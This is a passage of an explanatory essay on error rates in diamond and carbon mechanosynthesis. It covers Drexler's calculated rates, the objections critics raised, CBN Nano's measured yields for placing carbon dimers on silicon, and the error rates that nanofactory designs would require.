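At 300 kelvin, an error rate of one in a million requires an energy difference of 0.36 eV, one in a trillion 0.71 eV, and one in 10^15 about 0.9 eV. A difference of 0.9 eV doesn't look unreasonable, since it is only a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. But the wrong reaction often forms strong bonds too. Two outcomes can each release several electronvolts and still differ by only a few tenths, and no improvement in the arm will increase that difference.

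The straying calculation uses a version of the same formula. Bending an arm by 0.127 nanometres takes 0.50 eV if its stiffness is 10 N/m and 1.0 eV if it is 20 N/m. This energy is a barrier against the arm being in the wrong place. An engineer can raise it by building a thicker arm, but the chemistry of the tool and the surface fixes the barrier against a wrong reaction.

The formula compares two reactions that compete at the same moment, but some unwanted reactions can happen at any time while the tool is near the surface, so working slowly can make them more likely. Atoms at room temperature make roughly 6 × 10^12 attempts per second to cross a barrier, or about six million in a microsecond. To keep the chance of such a reaction below one in 10^15 during that microsecond, the barrier has to be about 1.3 eV. If the tool stays there for a whole second, as the tip of a laboratory microscope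 may, the barrier has to be about 1.65 eV.

### Drexler's error rates

These methods go back to Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. *Nanosystems* has one chapter on positional uncertainty and another on "transitions, errors, and damage". Freitas and Merkle report that his calculations give the arm an error rate of possibly 10^-15 per operation, a thousand times lower than the one in a trillion he gave in his 1991 popular account.

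The difference between those two figures matters less than it seems because the calculated error rate falls exponentially with stiffness and energy. With a tolerance of 0.127 nanometres, an arm at room temperature needs a stiffness of about 13 N/m for one error in a trillion and about 17 N/m for one in 10^15. Reducing unwanted reactions by the same factor takes another 0.18 eV.

For the same reason, a small error in the inputs can make the result badly wrong, and density functional theory is often off by 0.1 eV or more. If the true difference between two barriers is 0.2 eV smaller than calculated, an error rate calculated as 10^-15 is actually about 2 × 10^-12. If the difference is 0.5 eV smaller, the rate is about one in four million.

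Drexler tried to protect his results by leaving wide margins. Rintamaki notes with approval that in *Nanosystems* Drexler would rather reject a design that works than accept one that doesn't. Wide margins are a strong defence for positioning, because an arm designed for 40 N/m could lose a good deal of its stiffness before thermal noise became a problem. They are a weaker defence for the chemistry, because a designer can't add a margin at will and has to find a reaction that already has one.

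### Jitter and wobbly mountings

The chemist Martin Moskovits made the simplest version of the thermal objection in "Nanoassemblers: A Likely Threat?" (*Nanotechnology Law & Business*). He argued that thermal noise and quantum uncertainty would make a nanobot's limbs "jitter", making it an inaccurate assembler. Merkle replied, in a letter reproduced on the Foresight Institute's website, that Moskovits had ignored the standard literature. He cited the chapters of *Nanosystems* on energy surfaces and positional uncertainty, the book's designs for positioning devices, his own 1997 paper on such devices, and the simulations by Peng and colleagues.

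Merkle had the stronger argument. Thermal noise would make a floppy arm too inaccurate, as the table's figure for 5 N/m suggests, but Moskovits needed to show that nobody can build a stiff enough arm. He doesn't show this in the passages Merkle quotes, and diamond is about the stiffest material there is. Merkle cited only calculations and simulations, though. These are enough to answer the claim that jitter makes accurate assembly impossible, but not to establish how accurate a real machine would be.

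Jones made a better objection in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He accepted that *Nanosystems* "correctly lays out the framework" for thermal noise, but objected that Drexler had applied it to only one engineering design, by calculating the uncertainty at the tip of a single positioning arm. Jones wrote that keeping that uncertainty below the diameter of an atom is clearly necessary but not obviously sufficient. In proponents' simulations of molecular machines at the time, the software fixed certain points of the structure in place, whereas in a real machine the supports and mountings would be as wobbly as everything else.

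When several flexible parts connect the tool to the workpiece, the variances of their thermal motions add. Suppose the arm, its mounting and the support that holds the workpiece each have a stiffness of 20 N/m. Together they are only as stiff as a single spring of 6.7 N/m. By the spring formula, the chance of straying more than 0.127 nanometres would rise from 1 in 10^18 for the arm alone to about 3.5 in 10 million. The tool adds its own variance, because its bonds bend sideways much more easily than they stretch, and the heavier atoms that help it release its fragment make it even softer.

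Proponents had considered the problem. Freitas and Merkle call thermal noise a significant design constraint and say designers must attend to the stiffness of every component in the mechanical loop from the tool tip to the workpiece. They also examined the shell that supports the positioning device in one of their designs. They calculated that a pressure of three atmospheres would stretch a 10-nanometre-thick diamond wall by 0.002 nanometres in total, far too little to affect placement. They then treated the wall as a spring with its own thermal spread, as Jones's objection requires.

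So the mountings are a solvable problem on paper, though solving it makes the machine bulkier. Rintamaki goes further and thinks *Nanosystems* already dealt very rigorously with the criticisms about positional uncertainty in Jones's book *Soft Machines*. That is fair for a single arm, but less convincing for a complex mechanism in which many moving parts have to meet within tight tolerances while all of them vibrate. Jones proposed a direct test, a molecular dynamics simulation at a realistic temperature in which both the mechanism and its mounting are free to move. The simulation couldn't run long enough to count errors as rare as one in 10^15, but it could measure the spread in the parts' positions and so check whether the machine is as stiff as its designers think.

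### Errors that the formulas leave out

The spring formula applies to an undamaged tool aimed at the right point in a clean chamber. Several other kinds of error are possible, and some are likely to be much more common than one in 10^15.

The bell curve is centred on the target only if the tool is mounted correctly. Suppose a tool on a 20 N/m arm sits a constant 0.03 nanometres off to one side, a fifth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The chance of the tool straying too far is then about 8 in a trillion, several million times higher than for a centred tool. A factory could correct a constant offset if it had some way to detect and measure it.

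The formula assumes that only the spring acts on the tip. As a reactive fragment approaches the surface, nearby atoms attract it, and if the attraction grows quickly enough as the gap narrows, it partly cancels the spring's restoring force. In the extreme case, which occurs in atomic force microscopes, a soft probe suddenly snaps into contact. A stiff arm resists this better, but its effective stiffness is still lower near the surface than in empty space.

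The factory needs a vacuum to keep out stray molecules, which Jones expected to do irreversible damage. In a good laboratory vacuum of 10^-10 torr, less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, a stray gas molecule strikes any given site on a diamond surface about twice a day. If the site is exposed for a microsecond, the chance of a hit is about 2 in 100 billion. Not every hit does damage, but the chance of a hit is still more than ten thousand times the error rate that Drexler calculated.

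A very small sealed chamber would help. At the same pressure, a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side would contain on average three millionths of a gas molecule, so nearly all such chambers would be empty. Contaminants would then come mainly from the chamber's walls and the feedstock. Jones thought the feedstock inlet was the weak point. Drexler's selective pumps existed only as a rough sketch, and the pumps in living cells that proponents cite as evidence are flexible and don't need to be anywhere near 100% selective. A reader commented on Jones's post that ordinary industrial filters might already purify the feed well enough. Sorting the feed repeatedly might also help. If each stage let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, and the stages failed independently, five stages would reduce the contamination by a factor of 10^15, but nobody has built even one such stage out of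 stiff, diamond-like parts.

Natural background radiation deposits roughly a thousandth of a joule in each kilogram of matter per year. At that rate, an arm of four million carbon atoms would absorb an average of about 0.0005 eV a year. Since ionizing an atom takes around 30 eV, radiation would ionize an atom in the arm about once in 60,000 years. At a million operations per second, the arm would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations in that time, so ionizations would be negligibly rare compared with operations.

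The result is very different if a damaged arm keeps working. In a factory that runs for a year without checks, even if radiation is the only cause of damage and every hit ruins an arm, damaged arms would perform nearly one in 100,000 operations. The error rate therefore depends heavily on how quickly the factory finds and removes broken tools. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* overlooks this problem. In his reading, Drexler assumes that failures happen fast and are easy to detect, because at atomic distances and frequencies a broken part will soon stop the whole device. Rintamaki doubts that this holds for larger systems, where damage may build up slowly and go unnoticed. He suggests internal sensors, long-term testing and redundancy, though he adds that Drexler's designs already contain a good deal of redundancy.

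*Nanosystems* does discuss most of these hazards. Rintamaki's summary lists ionizing radiation, damage by light, damage by heat and stress, and stray reactive molecules among the subjects of its sixth chapter. But the total error rate is roughly the sum of the separate rates, so the highest one determines the result. A thermal error rate of 10^-15 matters little in practice if a contaminant spoils one operation in a billion.

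### Calculated or predicted?

The US National Research Council, which carried out the National Academies' 2006 review, took a position between Moskovits and Merkle. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform and what they might make, but not that these calculations reliably predicted the eventual error rates or the perfection and complexity of the products. It therefore favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the abstract models.

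In 2006, nobody had measured the error rate of any of the reactions that were supposed to build diamond. Proponents could fairly reply that engineers often rely on calculations before they build anything, but engineers who calculate the strength of a bridge can check their formulas against measurements of steel and of thousands of earlier bridges. The thermal-noise formula is standard physics and hardly needs such a check, but the tolerances, the barriers of the competing reactions and the frequency of damaged tools do, because a modest error in any of them can change the calculated error rate by many orders of magnitude.

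## What error rates have been measured?

The only known published counts of how often carbon mechanosynthesis fails come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. In its largest set of results, from 2026, about one operation in fifteen went wrong, compared with the one in 10^15 that Drexler calculated. The company's researchers worked on silicon, not diamond, and placed all their carbon at about 4 kelvin.

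### Atoms moved by tips

Earlier experiments, such as IBM's with xenon in 1990 and the Japanese one with silicon in 2003, showed that tips can move atoms, but we can learn little from them about error rates. In 2008 some of the Japanese researchers, with Yoshiaki Sugimoto as lead author, pressed a tip against a surface of silicon and tin until an atom on the tip changed places with one in the surface. They wrote the letters "Si" this way at room temperature. In 2017 Taleana Huff and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a tip to put single hydrogen atoms back onto a silicon surface.

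Experimenters often prepare a tip by touching it to a surface, which leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at the end. Two tips that seem equally sharp may therefore react differently, so an error rate measured with one would be a poor guide to the error rate of another. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes control over the atoms on both sides of the gap between tip and sample as a longstanding challenge.

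Philip Moriarty's objections in his 2004–2005 debate with Chris Phoenix were largely practical. To place a dimer, an experimenter has to find the tool, confirm what is on its tip, hit the chosen site and check the result, all without damaging either surface.

Moriarty's abandoned project on diamond never tested a reaction, so it produced no error rate either. Imaging of diamond has improved since then. In 2025, Sugimoto and his colleagues published atomic-resolution AFM images of a diamond surface. An experimenter today could probably see the build site, but would still need a reliable tool and a way to repair or replace it.

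### Turning the microscope round

Damian Allis recalled on his website that the group around Freitas and Merkle published its last theoretical paper on diamond mechanosynthesis in 2011 and then turned to patents. He was announcing the group's first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025). Huff, who had moved from Alberta to CBN Nano Technologies, and her co-authors showed that a small germanium compound could attach to silicon by three legs, with a fourth, reactive group pointing upwards. They didn't yet use the compound to build anything.

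Four months later, Barrera and colleagues described a way to do so. An ordinary STM scans a flat sample with a sharp tip, but in inverted-mode STM the flat surface is on the probe, and molecules scattered on the sample act as the sharp tips. The probe is a silicon chip, 3 millimetres on each side, with a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts the peak and leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide, on which structures will be built. Whenever the terrace passes over a molecule, the current through that molecule produces an image of the terrace.

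The method avoids several of Moriarty's difficulties. Every tool starts with the same chemical structure, and an upright one can be recognized by the clear image it produces. Moving to the next molecule is equivalent to fitting a new tip, but the build site remains the same. The operators can also renew the terrace at least a dozen times by reheating the chip. Before they had these chips, Barrera and colleagues tried to make crystalline silicon tips inside the microscope by pressing them into the sample, which took from a few hours to a month.

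The main tool molecule is a cage like adamantane, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon atom. Three legs ending in oxygen attach it to the sample. On top, the germanium holds a carbon dimer, which is capped with an iodine atom. Mann and colleagues had noticed in their simulations that loose active tools would disable one another, and the cap prevents this. Chemists can make and handle the capped molecules in bulk, and the operator uncaps each one only when it is needed.

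Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these tools for the dimer placements that CBN reported in May 2026. On the silicon face they used, surface atoms join in pairs that line up in rows, with troughs between the rows. Hydrogen covers the whole surface and makes it unreactive. To place one dimer, the operator goes through these steps:

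1. Remove two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough, with voltage pulses. This leaves two silicon atoms with a free bond each.
2. Move away from the build site and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off the tool.
3. Return and line up the tool with the middle of the prepared pair.
4. Set the voltage to zero and switch off the feedback that normally controls the height.
5. Bring the two surfaces together by a set distance, pull them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, go 0.05 nanometres deeper, less than half the length of the dimer, and try again.
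6. When the image shows that the tool has changed, move to a fresh tool and use it to inspect the site.

The first two steps use electricity, but the transfer itself needs only movement. This is an advance over the single bond that Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee formed with an STM in 1999. In the simulations by Cowie and colleagues, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two silicon atoms, and the bond to the germanium breaks as the tool withdraws. The dimer then stands upright briefly before tipping over and bonding to the silicon atom on the other side of the trough.

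### The right reaction on the wrong atom

Barrera and colleagues started with a simpler reaction, in which the uncapped tool pulls one hydrogen atom off the silicon. Carbon holds hydrogen about 2 eV more strongly than silicon does, so the intended product has a large energy advantage. When the tool is farther away, a barrier of about 1.2 eV prevents the transfer. Moving the tool closer lowers the barrier until it disappears, so the reaction can proceed even near absolute zero.

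The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, a yield of 96%. The paper's supplement shows that only 20 of those 27 were the atom the operator had aimed at. In the other seven cases, the reaction worked but the tool was off target. Barrera and colleagues then tried to remove a second hydrogen atom across the trough from the first. All 24 attempts removed exactly one atom, but three removed the wrong one.

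If the task is to remove a particular atom, the yields were 71% and 88%, and the error rate for the first atom was 29%, not 4%. These were early tests with few attempts. The 71% comes from 20 successes in 28 attempts, so the true yield could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 85%. Still, a factory needs the right reaction in the right place, so the lower yields are the relevant ones.

The one attempt that failed outright did much more damage. The tool apparently broke between two approaches, the next approach went too deep, and hydrogen came off a large area of the chip. The team had to cover it with hydrogen again before they could continue. This failure ruined the whole build site, but it counts the same as one misplaced atom in an average error rate.

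Some errors were easy to correct. A free bond can move from one silicon atom to the other in the same pair, sometimes by itself during scanning, and the operators could move it back with the microscope.

### Ninety-three per cent for carbon

Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four stages. They placed one dimer, put a second beside it, and then added another dimer to each so that both became chains of four carbon atoms. They repeated every stage many times, each time starting from a site where the earlier stages had succeeded.

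| Operation | Successes | Measured yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second dimer beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one dimer to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In total, 327 of 351 operations succeeded, a measured error rate of 6.8%. With this many attempts, the true rate is probably between 5% and 10%. The last stage has the lowest yield, perhaps because more can go wrong at a crowded site, but its interval overlaps with the others, so the difference could be chance.

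In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface instead of bonding to the intended site. Another eleven left features that each appeared only once and that Cowie and colleagues could not explain. In one case, the tool seems to have pulled out a silicon atom.

By subtraction, that leaves three or four failures. They probably produced the only wrong carbon structure that appeared repeatedly, during attempts at the last stage. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the new dimer may attach to the finished chain next to its target, or that it may attach to the right dimer but the lengthened chain then bonds to its neighbour instead of the silicon. In both cases, the error depends on what is next to the build site, so a yield for an isolated site can't simply be applied to a dense solid such as diamond, where every site has close neighbours.

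The extensions matter because they form carbon–carbon bonds, which any method of building diamond must do. But each chain lies across the trough with both ends on the silicon, so the product is still a flat pattern. The largest pattern Cowie and colleagues show is an X of nine dimers, or eighteen carbon atoms. The dimers stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

### Are they really carbon dimers?

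An STM image shows where electrons flow easily, not which elements are present, so Cowie and colleagues identify their product by indirect evidence. The tool's image changes in a characteristic way when the tool loses the dimer. The new feature looks like a simulated image of a dimer and doesn't match known defects of the silicon surface.

MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), at the same company, made what seems to be the same structure by another route. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, they put acetylene on bare silicon and used electrons from an ordinary metal tip to remove its two hydrogen atoms. They saw this happen six times with single molecules. Further pulses turned the resulting features into one another in nine cases but never back into acetylene, as one would expect of a single molecule that has permanently lost its hydrogen and can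 lie on the surface in three positions.

The identification is convincing enough to take the yields seriously, but it isn't independent. Both papers rely on simulated images, and MacLean and colleagues found that the match depended on their choice of approximation. For one arrangement of acetylene, the simulated image agreed poorly with the real one, and they had to identify the arrangement by other evidence. A different laboratory, or an instrument that can distinguish elements, could settle the matter. If the identification is wrong, the counts would still show a highly repeatable reaction, but not the one named in the title.

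### Bare silicon and a coin toss

The same tool performed much worse without the hydrogen. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the tool against bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. It left its dimer behind in 107 of 197 interactions, a yield of 54% (±7 percentage points). This figure is generous, because it counts a dimer in any of three orientations as a success. In many of the other interactions, the dimer stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

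An even split is unsurprising given the bond strengths. Blue and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.213 eV for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.184 eV for the new silicon–carbon bond, a difference smaller than the usual error of such calculations. A surface silicon atom is attached to the crystal by three weaker bonds of 2.2 to 2.6 eV each, which can break one after another. Because the outcomes were so unpredictable, the team could not aim for a particular structure that needed more than about five operations in a row.

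On the hydrogen-covered surface, Cowie and colleagues again calculated nearly equal bond strengths, 5.200 eV for the tool's germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 eV for the surface's silicon–carbon bond. The dimer nevertheless stayed on the silicon almost every time. By these figures, the tool narrowly fails the proponents' old rule that a fragment should bond more strongly to the surface than to the tool. The transfer as a whole releases energy because the dimer ends up with two bonds to silicon, but in the main simulated pathway the second of these forms only after the first tool bond has broken.

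So bond energies alone would have been a poor guide to this reaction. This lends some support to Peng and colleagues, who in 2006 simulated successful transfers with a germanium tool that had looked unfavorable in earlier energy calculations. It doesn't confirm their result, because their tool held the dimer differently and their surface was diamond. It also poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes to design thousands of reactions by computer, since the calculation could not predict the outcome of this one.

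Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to do only the unwanted reaction, pulling silicon out of the surface. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the dimer more tightly, at 5.488 eV. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 interactions at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left its dimer behind. They used it to cut an L-shaped hole by removing about ten silicon atoms one after another.

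They credit this "perfect selectivity" to exchanging a single atom. That is probably the main reason, but they also shortened the legs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%.

The count also seems to cover the type of reaction and not the exact result. In some cases one interaction disturbed two silicon atoms and left the second loose on the surface. Blue and colleagues show one case in which another tool then picked up the loose atom, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. This is useful because a factory would have to repair mistakes as well as avoid them, but it is a single example, and a person first had to notice the error in an image.

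Smalley expected that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction, and on bare silicon he was about half right. Covering the surface with hydrogen and opening only two bonds removed most of the alternative reactions. Designers can therefore improve a reaction by preparing the site as well as by changing the tool. But each improvement took new chemistry and tests, and nobody knows how many other reactions can be improved as much.

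### Why did anything fail at 4 kelvin?

Heat can't explain most of these failures. By the spring formula, cooling an arm from 300 to 4 kelvin reduces its thermal spread by a factor of almost nine. If a placement fails when the tool strays by more than 0.127 nanometres, thermal motion at 4 kelvin would cause 3% of attempts to fail only if the tool's stiffness were about 0.016 N/m. The arm considered earlier, at 10 N/m, is about 600 times stiffer. Quantum motion adds to the spread, but for a reasonably stiff molecule the total is still too small to explain the failures.

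The microscope is a more likely source of the aiming errors. It moves the chip with piezoelectric crystals, which change shape under a voltage. After a large movement, the crystals keep creeping for a while, and their position depends slightly on the direction they came from. The whole instrument also drifts. Barrera and colleagues correct for these effects by comparing successive images, but the correction is only approximate. The uncapped tool makes aiming harder because it resolves the rows of silicon atoms but not the individual pairs, so the operator has to work out the target's position from an earlier image.

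Cowie and colleagues suggest that limited control of position, sideways bending of the tool, or tunnelling may explain the nine cases in which the tool took a neighbouring hydrogen atom. Tunnelling is a quantum effect that allows a light atom like hydrogen to pass through an energy barrier it doesn't have enough energy to get over. Neither tunnelling nor bending requires heat, since a reactive tool can bend towards whatever attracts it. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

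These results neither contradict Drexler's thermal calculation nor test it. The errors that dominate in practice are ones his formula leaves out, and the error rates it predicts are far too low to show up in a few hundred attempts. Proponents can reasonably be encouraged that creep and drift are faults of a large laboratory instrument, since a machine 100 nanometres tall would not have the same crystals or the same distances over which to drift. Better control may well bring the error rate down too.

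Working at 4 kelvin also hides problems that would appear at room temperature. Suppose the tool or product must survive 1,000 seconds of imaging with at most a 1% chance of an unwanted reaction. A barrier of about 0.013 eV is enough to keep ordinary thermal reactions within that limit at 4 kelvin, but at 300 kelvin the barrier would have to be about 1.1 eV. Many side reactions that are too slow to matter in these experiments could therefore become common in a room-temperature factory, although a faster factory would give them less time to occur.

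When MacLean and colleagues put acetylene on silicon at roughly 100 kelvin, about three quarters of the molecules settled into an arrangement that earlier experimenters had never reported. At around 470 kelvin, none did. The researchers think the arrangement is only temporarily stable and changes into one of the others at room temperature. The successful removal of silicon at 77 kelvin is encouraging, but that is still 220 degrees below room temperature, and the team has published no comparable count for placing carbon at 77 kelvin.

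### What the yields leave out

The published yields exclude losses that occur before there is a suitable tool and a prepared site. Only some of the molecules on the sample give a good image of a hydrogen-covered chip, for reasons Barrera and colleagues don't yet understand, and others "break" during scanning. The operator avoids the bad molecules, which is sensible in a laboratory, but a factory would have to do so automatically or count each one as a failure.

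Each donation also uses up one tool molecule, so the X of nine dimers needed at least nine tools. These experiments had no equivalent of the reloading step in Drexler's factory, which would have to work about as reliably as the placement itself. The sample has plenty of fresh tools for small patterns, but the product can't grow large unless someone finds a way to replace or recharge them.

STM placement is also much slower than the million operations per second in Drexler's specification. Each placement requires several images, and an image commonly takes minutes. Automation might help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Faster operation would let experimenters measure lower error rates, because they need about three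 million successes in a row to show with reasonable confidence that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts.

Diamond would be harder than silicon in at least two ways. Neighbouring pairs of atoms along a surface row are about 0.25 nanometres apart on diamond and 0.38 on silicon, so a tool would have to aim about a third more finely. The dimer could also bond to carbon on either side, which changes the energies that determine where it stays. We therefore can't predict the result on diamond from the silicon yields.

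### Who has checked the results?

Every author of these papers works or has worked for CBN Nano Technologies, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents on parts of the work. The company's funding comes from the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, and from the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund. Blue and colleagues do not publish their underlying data, which they describe as part of the company's intellectual property, but academics may request it.

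The counts could still be right. Barrera and colleagues volunteered the off-target hydrogen atoms, and Cowie and colleagues list the failures they can't explain, details that promotional material would probably omit. But outsiders can't check the raw images to judge for themselves which attempts succeeded.

The papers circulated as preprints, before journal review. In 2025 Allis wrote that he hoped a journal would accept the first of them. Blue and colleagues mention that they used Microsoft Copilot to simulate peer reviewers' comments and then revised their text, which may have made it clearer but does not replace review by a sceptical chemist. As of early October 2026, no other laboratory is known to have repeated the experiments, and no independent expert has published a detailed assessment. Press coverage, such as Posch's (2026) *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode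 STM* on the technology site Hackaday, does not verify the data.

A well-equipped group should be able to replicate the work. Low-temperature STMs are common in surface physics, and Barrera and colleagues describe how to make the chips and identify the tool molecule. The company's patents may discourage commercial imitators, but they also disclose the synthesis.

### Older doubts that no longer hold

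Researchers have now placed hundreds of dimers with a germanium tool based on the simulated ones, though on a different surface. If the results hold up, the remarks by titotal and Rintamaki about the lack of experiments are out of date.

Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection fails for this reaction, because the tool released its dimer in the right place more than 90% of the time, without an enzyme or water. He could still be right that only a few reactions will work this well, since CBN has published yields for only a few.

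Moriarty's doubts were about placing a dimer on diamond, and nobody has proved him wrong about that. On silicon, the practical obstacles he listed were serious, but a team of several dozen people overcame them after years of work. This work also provides the first good examples of the experiments that the National Academies had asked for. It doesn't yet answer Jones's objection to machines that need deep cold and a vacuum, because nobody has shown that the carbon placements work under other conditions.

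## How low must the error rate be to build something large?

Suppose each placement goes wrong with probability p, and an error at one step does not affect the others. A part that takes N placements then comes out perfect with probability

(1 − p)^N

For small p this is almost exactly e^(−Np), where Np is the average number of errors per part. Whether an error rate is low enough therefore depends on the number of steps.

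Cowie and colleagues measured yields of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% for the four stages of their eight-atom pattern, which multiply to a success rate of about 70% for the whole pattern. Multiplying them is valid even if the stages affect one another, because each yield counts only attempts in which the earlier stages succeeded. That rate is respectable for eight atoms, but it falls quickly as steps are added. If every step worked 97% of the time, ten steps in a row would succeed 74% of the time, a hundred steps about 5%, and a thousand steps about six times in 100 trillion.

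| Error rate per placement | Placements in a part that comes out perfect half the time |
|---|---|
| 6.8% (measured average for carbon on silicon) | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million |
| 1 in a trillion (Drexler's popular figure, calculated) | 690 billion |
| 1 in 10^15 (*Nanosystems*, calculated) | 690 trillion |

For half of all parts that take a million placements to be perfect, the error rate must be about 7 in 10 million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the measured rate. Drexler's arm has four million atoms, so it would take two million placements if each added a carbon dimer (two atoms). For the same yield, its error rate would have to be half as high, about 3.5 in 10 million.

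A large product will never be perfect. Even with one error in a trillion, a kilogram of diamond would contain about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. In the popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler wrote that large products made at this error rate could have "just a few atoms out of place", but that is true only of specks. Three trillion carbon atoms make a diamond cube less than three thousandths of a millimetre wide. A factory can use imperfect parts as long as they work, and there are several ways to get working parts from an imperfect process.

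### Checking every step

Checking each placement and retrying if it failed works when the failed attempt leaves the build site unchanged. CBN's operators already repeat attempts that change nothing, and the published outcomes have no category for them, so the 6.8% seems to consist of attempts that changed the site in the wrong way. If the tool pulled an atom out of the surface, another try with a carbon tool won't put it back.

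The operator then has to undo the damage, as Blue and colleagues did when they picked up one stray silicon atom. Each kind of damage needs its own repair reaction, which is hard to design for the failures that nobody could explain. If repairs worked about as often as placements do, one round would reduce the error rate from 6.8% to about 0.5%. Further rounds would help only if the failed repairs didn't make things worse.

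Inspection also misses some errors, which limits what repair can achieve. Suppose it misses one wrong placement in a hundred, and the machine corrects all the others perfectly. With an initial error rate of 6.8%, about 7 placements in 10,000 would still be wrong, enough to spoil half of all parts with 950 placements. For half of all million-placement parts to be free of errors, inspection could miss only about one error in 100,000.

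Inspection also takes time. At 20 minutes of imaging per placement, one microscope would need 38 years to check a million placements. A factory would need a much faster sensor, but proponents have generally tried to do without one. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003), one of the most detailed published designs for such a factory, avoids sensing wherever possible because some familiar sensors don't work at that scale and others would take up too much room. Its machines mostly follow instructions without checking the results, which makes sense only if the error rate is already very low.

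### Throwing bad blocks away

It takes less work to build the product from blocks, test each block once and discard the bad ones. With an error rate of one in a million, a product that takes a billion placements would contain about a thousand errors if built in one piece. Suppose instead that one machine builds blocks at a million placements per second, that each test takes a second and misses 1% of bad blocks, and that joining the blocks never fails.

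| Placements per block | Blocks built perfectly | Blocks built in total | Building time | Testing time | Bad blocks in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 101,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 10 of 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 11,000 | 18 minutes | 3 hours | 10 of 10,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 2,700 | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 17 of 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | more than 99 of 100 |

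Small blocks waste little material, but the machine spends nearly all its time testing them. Blocks of a million placements are the quickest, although the machine discards most of them. With blocks of ten million, the method fails because perfect blocks are so rare that almost every block that passes the test is a bad one that the test missed.

A faster test would favour smaller blocks, but a few bad blocks would still pass it. If each block took 100,000 placements, the test could miss only about one bad block in 1,500 for half the products to be flawless.

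Phoenix's blocks would be 200 nanometres wide and contain about a billion atoms each. He calculated that checking every block in a 10.5-centimetre product by touch would involve 8.6 × 10^17 faces with a total area of 34,000 square metres. He would rather check after the factory has joined the blocks into larger ones, because the area to check halves each time the blocks double in width. The factory would also detect some bad blocks because they wouldn't fit. Neither method finds a fault inside a block. Phoenix accepts this because background radiation will damage some blocks anyway and designers must allow for them, which is reasonable as long as failed blocks are rare.

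Blocks also have a minimum size, because they need room for joints. The smallest joint in Phoenix's design, a set of interlocking ridges, measures about 3 by 6 nanometres and is 8 nanometres high. In solid diamond, that volume holds about 25,000 atoms, or 12,500 dimers. For half of these joints to be perfect, the error rate would have to be about one in 18,000. A factory could bond smaller pieces together chemically, but each bond would be another mechanosynthetic step with its own error rate. Freitas and Merkle's fallback answer to Smalley was to start from fragments of 10 to 100 atoms made by ordinary chemistry. This would reduce the number of steps in proportion to the size of the fragments, but it helps only if they react as reliably as dimers.

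### Spares

Some failures affect the machines that make the blocks. Phoenix's factory joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, and it has nine machines for every eight blocks. If each machine fails with a small probability q, the group fails only when at least two of the nine machines fail, which has a probability of about 36q².

Phoenix estimates that radiation has a 0.024% chance of disabling a block-making machine each year. If every eight machines have one spare, the chance that a group of nine fails is about 2 in a million. He then gives every eight groups a spare group, which reduces the chance of failure to about 1.5 in 10 billion. Each level of spares adds 12.5% to the mass of the machines, and the four levels he proposes add about 60%.

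But spares make things worse if the machines are too unreliable. In Phoenix's arrangement, this happens when each machine's probability of failure is above 3.2%. If 10% of the machines fail, 23% of the groups do, and at the next level 64%. A few spares can make a reliable process extremely reliable, but an unreliable process needs many more.

Phoenix's simplest way to handle a failed block is to leave it in place and shut down the machine that made it. Radiation would disable about one machine in 10 million this way during each three-hour production cycle. Misplaced atoms could disable many more. If every misplaced atom ruined a billion-atom block, an error rate of one in 10^15 would disable about 0.3% of the machines in a year of continuous work, which four levels of spares could handle. An error rate of one in 10^12 would disable about 95%. Phoenix says that a factory with too many such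 errors would need a mechanism to detect and discard failed blocks. That would complicate the design, but it doesn't look like a fundamental obstacle.

### Parts that can live with defects

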